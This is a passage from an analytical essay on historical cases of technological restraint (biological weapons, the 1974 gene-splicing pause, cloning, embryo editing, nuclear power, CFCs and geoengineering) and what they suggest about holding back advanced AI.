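In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by a veteran of the Geneva meetings, points out that the subject took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that no plan followed. At an American event in Geneva that December, officials talked a great deal about AI but hardly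 mentioned verification. The annual meeting of the convention's members lasted one day, because Russia had blocked the agenda. The following March, DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told senators that officials were trying to make the AI system a reality "in the very near term". AI could help to sort through declarations and trade records, but it is hard to see how software would get inspectors into a military laboratory.

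The working group made better progress on its report in 2026. By the end of its August session, delegates had provisionally agreed 93.5% of the text, including almost everything on what future talks about verification might cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Members are therefore close to agreeing on how to discuss inspections, but still far from introducing them. An earlier draft would have set up another group to develop measures for checking compliance, possibly including legally binding ones. The United States queried the words "legally-binding" in August, and Iran and Russia had raised objections at earlier sessions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another dispute, over whether countries may refuse to sell one another biological materials and equipment. The group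 works by consensus, so any member can block the whole report. Italy's ambassador, who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

The group's final session opened on 7 December 2026, aiming to send recommendations to a conference of all members in 2027. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, complained in a video message that the convention has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science. He also warned that AI and biotechnology are making biology's destructive power easier to obtain, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. That threatens the ban in a way the Soviet programme did not, because it could undermine the judgement behind Nixon's renunciation, that germs were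 of little military use. If new technology makes them more useful, the convention has no inspectors to check that states comply.

Other governments still depend on what Russia chooses to tell them. After a worker from a plague research centre in Siberia died, the United States warned Moscow in October 2026 that its failure to disclose details went against its health obligations, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (Knox, 2026) reported that the request was formal. As with Sverdlovsk 47 years earlier, outsiders were waiting for Moscow to explain what had happened, though no public evidence connects this death with weapons.

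### Giving up what one can spare

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 even though it did not trust the Soviet Union to do the same. Its nuclear weapons would deter an attack whether or not the Soviets kept theirs, so being deceived would do it little harm. A country can safely keep an agreement it cannot verify if cheating by the other side would leave it no worse off.

Few people who want to build advanced AI would accept the risk of being deceived by a rival, because nothing they already have could replace the technology and their country might never catch up. An agreement between rivals to hold back would therefore need much better verification than the Biological Weapons Convention has. Banning a purpose, as the convention does, would not help much either, because people who fear advanced AI mostly fear the system itself, even if it is built for peaceful reasons.

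Two of the American reasons also apply to AI to some extent. Meselson's point about cheap copies applies to any leader whose discoveries make the work easier for those behind. AI companies' rivals have often caught up with them within months. But a company that earns money from its lead will find the argument less persuasive than a government that was paying to store germs.

The other reason is that biological weapons are hard to control. Nixon spoke of their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences," and a country gains little from a weapon that may harm its own people. Governments that came to believe this of advanced AI would have a selfish reason not to build it, even if a rival did. Persuading them would be harder than it was in 1969, because AI is already useful and profitable at levels that its owners think they can control, while biological weapons were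 never profitable.

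## Gene splicing and the editing of human embryos

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists around the world to stop certain gene-splicing experiments, including some they might have done themselves. Nobody had fallen ill, and no government had asked for a halt. Other scientists complied, but the pause lasted only about seven months, and a large industry later grew out of the work. Biologists and governments have held back for much longer from cloning people and from editing the genes of embryos that will become children.

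### The pause of 1974

The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop, where it alarmed the microbiologist Robert Pollack. As Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Pollack telephoned Berg to object. He worried that tumour genes might get into E. coli, a bacterium that laboratories grow in bulk and that also lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the work because he could not be certain that the laboratory's staff were safe.

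By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had found a much easier way to splice genes. They put a gene for antibiotic resistance into E. coli, where it worked and copied itself. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers, and the academy asked Berg for help.

The letter that followed, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The letter asked only for careful thought about a third type, splicing ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. The signatories, who included Cohen and Boyer, admitted that they were judging "potential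 rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile research.

Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the pause. Szilard had failed to get the same cooperation from nuclear physicists in 1939, when one team in Paris was enough to defeat his plan. Berg's group had an easier task because they were asking for months rather than an indefinite silence, and most biologists could get on with other experiments. Cheating also had little point, since academic scientists get credit for discoveries by publishing them, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed the person who did it.

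About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume gene-splicing experiments. Sixteen journalists attended, as did representatives of several companies (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*). The participants agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The conference's summary statement, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), set out four levels of containment. At the lowest, scientists wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind airlocks and showered on the way out. For riskier experiments, they also had to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory.

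Some experiments stayed off limits, including splicing DNA from highly dangerous germs and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make something harmful. But the participants expected to relax the rules. They wrote that protection should be strictest at first and change as scientists learned more about the risks.

### Rules, companies and insulin

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funds most American medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. For each kind of experiment, the NIH specified a level of physical protection, from P1 to P4, and a type of bacterium. In the middle category, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

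The guidelines at first bound only scientists whom the NIH funded. Other federal agencies adopted them, and most companies followed them voluntarily, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982). Members of Congress introduced bills ranging from a licensing system to a complete moratorium, but none passed. Some towns went further. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard is, imposed its own moratorium and lifted it early in 1977 after a bitter debate.

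Commercial competition arrived at almost the same time as the rules. Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, founded Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson in 1976. Genentech and teams at Harvard and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), wanted to make human insulin in bacteria so that diabetics would no longer depend on insulin from pigs and cattle. *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) warns against treating this simply as a race, because the universities and the company had different aims. The rules still came under strain in early 1977, when scientists at UCSF found that they had cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier (a piece of DNA that takes a gene into bacteria) that the NIH had not fully approved. They said they had broken the guidelines by mistake, and they repeated the work with an approved carrier.

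The guidelines also affected who won. The Harvard team wanted to copy the natural human gene, which required the strictest containment, so in 1978 it took its experiment to a British military laboratory at Porton Down. Genentech's partners instead built the gene from chemicals, and synthetic genes were exempt from the toughest restrictions on human DNA. Genentech succeeded first and licensed its method to the drug company Eli Lilly. *1976*, a short history by the US genome institute NHGRI, records that human insulin was on the market by 1982.

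By then the NIH had removed most of the restrictions. It revised the guidelines in 1978, after concluding they were unnecessarily strict. In January 1980 it lowered the requirements for many experiments with K-12, the laboratory strain of E. coli scientists used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, proposed making the guidelines entirely voluntary, but in February 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions the agency funded.

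Money and evidence both favoured looser rules, so their influence is hard to separate, but the evidence alone was probably enough to loosen them. By 1979 Maxine Singer, who had co-chaired the 1973 conference session that first raised the alarm, was concerned that the NIH was relaxing the guidelines too slowly. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. The critics who had thought the work harmless were right, though nobody could have known that in 1974.

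The committee did not deal with deliberate misuse. In June 1982 it decided not to forbid the use of recombinant DNA in germ weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention already did. The Soviet Union was secretly breaking that convention at the time.

Recombinant DNA is therefore a case of a short pause followed by rapid development. It shows that competing scientists can stop long enough to agree on precautions, and that a pause can help a technology by making the public trust it. Berg's group never tried to prevent the technology, so the case is no evidence that people can. Berg thought the same method would fail for later disputes, partly because economic self-interest now complicated them. The scientists asked to stop in 1974 had careers at stake, but hardly any had a company, whereas the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI was addressed to laboratories with investors and products.

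### Human cloning

A clone is a genetic copy, like an identical twin born later. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 by putting the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell into an egg. They made 277 such eggs to get one lamb. When they announced the result in 1997, governments moved quickly to stop anyone from cloning people. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against human cloning for signature in 1998, Britain made it a crime in 2001, and the United Nations passed a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. The United States has no federal law that bans human cloning outright, although several states do, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says nobody may attempt it without the agency's permission.

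In the decades since Dolly, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned person. A religious sect announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never let anyone test the claim. Technical difficulty was much of the reason at first, but it has been less of a barrier since January 2018, when Chinese scientists reported two healthy cloned monkeys. To produce them, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. A team willing to put many women through failed pregnancies could probably clone a person today.

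Few people want human cloning enough to accept its drawbacks. Infertile couples have other ways to have children, and any competitive edge from cloning would take decades to appear, as the founders of Mechanize point out. Some people did announce plans to clone humans, but the law and other scientists' disapproval made it much harder for them to recruit competent help.

### He Jiankui's experiment

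Heritable editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos, so a child can pass the change on to descendants. Ordinary gene therapy changes only some of a patient's cells. In 2023, the FDA approved the first therapy based on CRISPR, a tool that finds a chosen stretch of DNA and cuts it. The therapy treats sickle cell disease.

Scientists had an informal moratorium on using CRISPR to make babies until November 2018, when the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had the virus, but doctors already had a safe way to stop a father from passing it on, so the editing put the twins at risk for little benefit. A third edited child was born later. Several American scientists had known about the plan but not made it public.

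Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000, according to *Scientific American*. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called in the journal *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. They wanted governments to commit to the moratorium, rather than relying on scientists as the 1974 letter had done.

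Scientific American reports that some people took the births as a sign that embryo editing is safe, because nobody has reported any problems with the girls. This absence of reports is very weak evidence, since no independent team has published a full examination of the girls, and some harms might appear only in adulthood or in the girls' own children.

He Jiankui's experiment shows that a norm among scientists cannot stop a determined individual with access to a fertility clinic. But no one is known to have repeated it in the eight years since. Someone could have done so secretly, because the outside world learned of the first pregnancies only after the twins were born, but that person would have given up the fame that He wanted.

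### The start-ups

The longest-lasting part of the restraint now faces commercial pressure. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who has edited embryos for research, told Undark that in six years in the field he had seen no sign of anyone pushing to bring embryo editing into the clinic until several companies appeared in 2025 (*Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*, 2026).

Cathy Tie, an entrepreneur once married to He Jiankui, announced one of them that summer under the name Manhattan Project. Tie told NPR (2025) that the company wanted to "do this in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". It was later renamed Manhattan Genomics and closed in March 2026 because of what Tie called "co-founder conflict". A California rival, Bootstrap Bio, had shut down in late 2025. According to a news report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group that opposes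 heritable editing, the two companies closed because of money issues and internal conflict.

Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, on 19 March 2026. At its launch, the company said that it would work only in the United States and that an independent ethics board would oversee its research. Stein (2026) reported in September, in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, that the company was trying to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. It was still testing its technology on cells.

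Preventive, in San Francisco, is the best funded of these companies. It has raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to Sharma (2025), in *This startup wants to edit embryos, and tech giants are paying*. That is a large sum for laboratory research on embryos but a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier AI model.

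None of these companies is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and doing so would be illegal in the United States. Since 2015 Congress has forbidden the FDA to accept any application involving edited embryos, and nobody can run a clinical trial without the agency's permission. The ban is part of a spending law, so Congress must renew it each year. It does not cover privately funded laboratory work, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Jewish World Review. A company can therefore legally develop the whole method and then lobby for permission to use it.

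Some are looking for ways around the ban. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let patients use unapproved treatments. Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* covers an earlier case of going abroad. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Italy and Israel who had an inherited blood disease. He did not have his university's approval, and the NIH withdrew some of his funding, a penalty that would not affect a private start-up without such grants.

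Patents offer another form of control. The Broad Institute, which licenses two newer and more precise forms of CRISPR called base editing and prime editing, told Undark that its licences prohibit using them to make heritable edits in humans. This ban could deter an American company with valuable assets to lose, but a clinic in a country with weak patent enforcement might ignore it.

Regulators elsewhere are still deciding what to do. South Africa's research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patients' advocates raised concerns, and began a new consultation with a meeting in Pretoria in October 2026, as Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports. In 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy companies and scientists called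 for a ten-year global ban on heritable editing, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Their members have a commercial reason to support a ban, since another scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in their treatments.

Ethicists are divided too. According to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework* (2026), Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that the case for prohibition would weaken if scientists could make edits reversible. But undoing an edit later would not help a child whom the edit had already harmed.

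Embryo editing is not ready. CRISPR sometimes changes the wrong part of the DNA, and it may edit some of an embryo's cells but not others. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells to check, so a test can look perfect while other cells carry mistakes. In *Why some researchers are editing human genes in embryos* (Hernandez, 2026), an OPB radio interview, Ashley Smart, who reported the story for Undark, said that some people expect embryo editing to be ready for a pregnancy within a year or two. Most of the experts Smart spoke to said three to five years or longer, and some professional bodies say decades. The restraint so far has applied to an unreliable technology, and it will be harder to maintain if anyone makes the technology reliable.

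### Was anyone tempted?

A sceptic can say that holding back from heritable editing has taken little restraint, because hardly anyone needs it. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already use in vitro fertilisation (IVF), have a clinic test the embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing is necessary only if every embryo would inherit the disease, as when both parents have sickle cell disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders, reported in Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States would meet this condition, or less than one in 300,000. The researchers thought even this was probably too high.

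The numbers are larger elsewhere. A 2020 report by the American and British science academies estimated that as many as 200 couples in India would be certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and that thousands in sub-Saharan Africa might be certain to pass on sickle cell disease. Demand could also grow in rich countries. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, suggests that editing could eventually help women who produce only a few embryos and cannot spare any. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that gene therapy can save patients' lives without stopping them from passing on their mutations. More patients may therefore face the choice of whether to edit their embryos. Even so, preventing disease alone would probably support only a small industry.

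Enhancement could attract many more customers. At a conference in Berkeley in 2025, Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, showed a slide describing heritable modification as "Only for Enhancement" and said that 99% of the people in the room wanted a smarter baby. His audience was not typical, and nobody yet knows how to raise intelligence by editing an embryo, because so many genes each have a tiny effect. But another company, Nucleus Genomics, apparently expects to find buyers even for a much weaker product. It advertises a $5,999 service that it claims helps parents choose embryos for traits such as intelligence and eye colour. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* dismisses this as hype.

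The reply to the sceptic is that demand is small partly because heritable editing is illegal and most scientists disapprove of it. Parents do not ask for a service that clinics cannot legally offer, and investors hesitate to fund research that may never lead to a legal product. The same pressures keep scientists quiet. A 2026 column republished by the Center for Genetics and Society describes researchers who privately favour embryo editing but are mostly too timid to say so publicly, no doubt with He's imprisonment in mind.

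The burst of start-ups in 2025 supports this reply to some extent. The tools had improved, wealthy investors had become interested, and some observers thought the Trump administration might relax the rules, but the number of couples who needed embryo editing had not risen much. If expectations about the law can bring companies into a market, strict laws can presumably keep them out. The argument is stronger for enhancement than for disease, because most couples trying to avoid passing on a disease could still use IVF and embryo testing even if editing were legal.

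Advanced AI differs on both counts, because no law or taboo holds down demand for it and no existing product can do everything it would do. Congress also barred applications for edited embryos a decade before the first of these start-ups appeared, when no company had money to lose. A legislature that tried to stop advanced AI now would have to overcome opposition from companies that have invested enormous sums and from the more than a billion people who use their products.

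## Nuclear power, CFCs and geoengineering

Nuclear power, the refrigerants called CFCs and cooling the planet with reflective particles each promised benefits worth billions of dollars a year, at least on paper. That makes them better tests of whether people can hold back a technology with a large market than embryo editing, which has never earned anyone much money. The United States almost stopped building nuclear plants, while France built dozens. Nearly every country gave up CFCs, and no country has tried to cool the planet.

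### Two surveys of restraint

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, collects examples of what it calls resisted technological temptations. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect them. The researchers looked for candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, then chose promising ones to investigate. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the three cases they had finished investigating by 2023, with rough estimates of the value given up.

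| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet (geoengineering) | Large countries and global organisations | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year |
| Testing vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives in the Covid-19 pandemic |

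These figures measure losses to society, and no single company or country could have captured most of that value. Earlier Covid vaccines would have saved many lives, for instance, but Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling them two months sooner. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. It can't determine whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

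AI Impacts concludes that social norms can outweigh large incentives, especially when enforceable rules support them. This is partly because people blame regulators for approving something harmful, but rarely for blocking something useful.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, searched more widely and has listed about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper study. *Paths Untaken*, an essay on the legal forum Verfassungsblog (2022), describes some of them. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, which speeds up a loom, in 1733. For centuries nobody built mechanised sawmills in England, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

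Other cases of restraint were deliberate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust", and Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb was never built. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think". Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than rational self-interest would predict, and often better than people expected at the time.

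### Why the United States stopped building reactors

Nuclear plants produce steady electricity with little air pollution or carbon dioxide. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023), France gets about 70% of its electricity from them and the United States about 20%.

Americans have protested against nuclear power for about as long as the industry has existed. In the early 1960s local opponents stopped a plant from being built at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, and similar campaigns grew into national organisations. They never won a national ban, even after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. But federal regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as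 much.

Regulation was only one cause. Growth in demand for electricity slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made long projects more expensive, so utilities were already cancelling reactors before Three Mile Island. They have finished only two reactors that they began building after 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Those two began operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and together cost more than $30 billion.

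The slowdown also kept reactors expensive, because American companies had fewer orders and so fewer chances to learn how to build them more cheaply. Builders usually find cheaper ways to make something as they make more of it, and AI Impacts says this was happening with reactors until about 1970.

France responded to the oil crisis with the Messmer Plan, which aimed to produce most of the country's electricity from nuclear power. The government announced it without a debate in parliament, and French protesters were much less successful than American ones. Both countries had the same technology, but France had little oil or gas of its own, while the United States had plenty of coal and later cheap gas. Politics and access to other fuels both help explain why only France kept building reactors.

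To estimate what the United States lost, AI Impacts supposes that nuclear plants replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year. If nuclear power were $20 cheaper than coal per megawatt-hour, the country would save $16 billion a year. It would also avoid about 20,000 early deaths from air pollution and $30 billion in climate damage. These benefits are well above the range in the group's summary table, and they depend on building reactors as cheaply as South Korea does, at a quarter of the American cost. Even then, the direct saving over natural gas would be marginal.

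Germany is a clearer case of restraint because it closed plants that already worked. Angela Merkel's government decided to phase out nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, and the last plants shut in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of the country's nuclear plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year. The estimated benefit of avoiding nuclear waste and accident risks was only $0.2 billion a year.

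### Data centres and the nuclear revival

AI companies have helped revive interest in nuclear power because their data centres need a lot of steady electricity. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island once its owner restarted it. The reactor had closed in 2019 because it could not compete with cheap gas. The consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, in *The New Nuclear Delivery Model* (2026), describes growing federal support, most recently $17.5 billion in financing.

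Attitudes have changed in Europe too. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and 94% of voters rejected a return to it in 2011. *Italy's nuclear return marks a victory for reason over fear*, an opinion piece in The European, celebrates the country's change of course and blames the original decision on panic.

So far the revival has changed politics and investment more than the supply of electricity. Each new Vogtle reactor took about ten years to build, so a similar project begun in 2026 would not help data centres until well into the 2030s. Pendleton, Levite and Dalton (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, point out that nuclear power has had similar periods of optimism since the 1950s. About 70 reactors are under construction worldwide, but *The Nuclear Energy Race* argues that the West is being left behind.

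The American slowdown in nuclear power has lasted more than four decades, but for much of that time electricity demand grew slowly and gas was cheap. The slowdown came under serious pressure when some of the world's richest companies wanted more power. Restraint that lasts while there is only a modest incentive to abandon it may therefore end when that incentive grows.

### How governments got rid of CFCs

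Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were profitable for half a century. They don't burn and aren't very toxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were drifting into the stratosphere and releasing chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that protects living things from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. AI Impacts lists CFCs as a plausible case of resisted temptation but has not investigated the case.

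The industry disputed the warning. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but mostly stopped around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of the main CFCs in rich countries by the end of the 1990s.

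A country that stayed out could have kept selling CFCs while others protected the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol discouraged this by requiring members to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty and, later, to stop selling to them. Members also agreed to restrict imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more customers. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

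The treaty also changed what was profitable. A ban in the United States alone would have helped DuPont's foreign rivals, but a nearly worldwide ban created a market for substitutes that DuPont was well placed to sell. CFCs brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making them. In 1992 governments moved the deadline for ending production in rich countries forward to 1996. Substitutes arrived faster than much of the industry had predicted. Some electronics companies, which had used CFCs to clean circuit boards, switched to water or found they could skip the cleaning.

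Companies knew of possible substitutes for CFCs in 1987 but had not developed them for most uses. The prospect of a ban gave them a reason to do so. This supports Drago's argument that people can create substitutes deliberately, although a refrigerant is much easier to replace than advanced AI. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

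The United States was not really in a prisoner's dilemma over CFCs. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting them would benefit Americans far more than it cost, even if no other country joined in, largely by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol was still useful because other countries' emissions also harmed Americans.

Some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities took action. Monitoring stations could measure the gas in the air, so inspectors could know that somebody was cheating without finding every illegal factory.

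### Cooling the planet

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the environment on a large scale to counter climate change. In the most studied version, aircraft would spray tiny particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, mostly by avoiding damage from climate change.

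The incentive for any one country or company is much smaller. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year on balance. A coastal city could build levees for the same money or less, and an oil company would gain little and risk a public backlash.

The estimate of worldwide benefits also assumes that the side effects are much less harmful than the warming, which is uncertain. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* describes computer simulations in which the particles offset global warming but had extreme effects on rainfall and temperature in some regions. Geoengineering Monitor (2022), which campaigns against the technology, warns that if spraying suddenly stopped while carbon dioxide was still rising, the planet would warm very quickly.

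Scientists long treated geoengineering as taboo. Before 2006 they published only one or two papers on it a year, according to AI Impacts. That year Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland for research on ozone, broke the taboo. By 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing each year. But most climate scientists still opposed it, and their views influenced the government agencies that fund research.

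Even small outdoor experiments met opposition. In 2015, Harvard researchers began planning one called SCoPEx, which would release particles of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, from a balloon and measure how they behaved. Harvard set up an outside advisory committee in 2019, according to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*. The team planned a test flight over Kiruna, in northern Sweden, for June 2021. The Harvard Crimson reported that the flight would not have released any particles, but that the Swedish Space Corporation suspended it under pressure from the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in Scandinavia.

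The advisory committee had recommended consulting the Swedish public, including Indigenous people, before any flight, and the Keutsch Group, which ran the experiment, agreed. The experiment never flew. When Harvard ended the project in March 2024, the Saami Council welcomed the decision and said that manipulating the atmosphere conflicted with its principle of respecting the natural world. Two months later the city council of Alameda, California, unanimously halted another team's experiment, which sprayed salt particles over the sea and which the city had learned about from the *New York Times*.

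These opponents stopped tests that posed little physical danger because they objected to where the research might lead. The result is partly circular, since governments hesitate to use geoengineering because nobody has shown that it is safe, and for the same reason opponents block experiments that could help researchers find out.

Research has also had very little money. The Salata Institute (2024), Harvard's climate centre, put worldwide funding at about $95 million from 2008 to 2021, or less than $7 million a year. AI Impacts' lowest estimate of the annual benefit is about 150,000 times that yearly amount. Perhaps nobody is cooling the planet yet simply because the worst of climate change lies ahead, but that doesn't explain why governments have spent so little on finding out whether they could. Gruener (2026) writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that after six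 decades nobody knows whether the world could ever use the technology responsibly.

### The companies that want to try

Private companies are now less cautious than the universities. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, began launching balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from Mexico in 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. After Mexico said it would ban such releases, the company moved its launches to the United States. By 2025 it had released only about 0.1 tons of the gas, according to Poulin. Its main effect has been to annoy geoengineering researchers, who fear that it discredits their work.

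Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, is more serious. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that it has raised $75 million since 2023. In May 2026 it disclosed that its particles are silica and half a micron wide. It hopes governments will eventually pay it to spray millions of tons of the particles about 11 miles up. A 2023 presentation to investors forecast full deployment as soon as 2035 and revenue of about $1.5 billion a year, though Stardust says the presentation no longer reflects its thinking. Revenue of $1.5 billion would be only about 0.15% of the lowest estimate of what the world would gain.

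Stardust also published its own safety rules in April 2026, according to *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026). Critics replied that a company with a product to sell should not decide what counts as safe. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* says Stardust reportedly has no current plans for outdoor tests. The company has tested equipment outdoors, using materials such as the white smoke used in air shows, but denies that these tests were geoengineering experiments.

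The stigma is weakening in other ways. Britain's research agency ARIA is spending £57 million on 26 projects, which may include a few small outdoor experiments. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reported on a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders that autumn. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) warns that governments and companies increasingly seem to want a strategic advantage from geoengineering, which could turn slow research into a race.

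But opposition is also spreading. Between 2024 and 2026, many American state legislatures considered bills to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research on solar geoengineering and its use, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* argues against such bans. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports that researchers found international law weighs against using the technology.

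A company could not easily defy the great powers. Erin Sikorsky, who runs a think tank on climate and security, told Hiar that the United States and China "could stop somebody from doing this if they wanted to". The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the climate. Stardust also depends on governments as customers, so they could deny it a market by refusing to buy.

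### Merely uneconomic, or merely forgotten?

A sceptic can object that these surveys count technologies as restrained when they were simply bad investments. Some of Maas's examples are vulnerable to this objection. *Paths Untaken* says that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century because buyers thought petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries are a more obvious explanation. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous, but they were also very expensive.

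The objection is weaker for nuclear power. American reactors were uneconomic partly because regulation made them expensive, and raising costs is one of the main ways a government can restrain an industry. Cheap gas would have hurt the industry anyway, so restraint accounts for only part of its decline. But construction costs cannot explain why Germany closed working plants, and CFCs were still profitable when governments banned them.

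Maas makes the opposite objection, that people underestimate how often restraint succeeds. Abandoned weapons projects end up in footnotes or secret files, so they are less well known than the weapons that countries built. When historians do find an abandoned project, they may assume that it could never have worked. Maas therefore thinks there may be more cases of restraint than the known ones.

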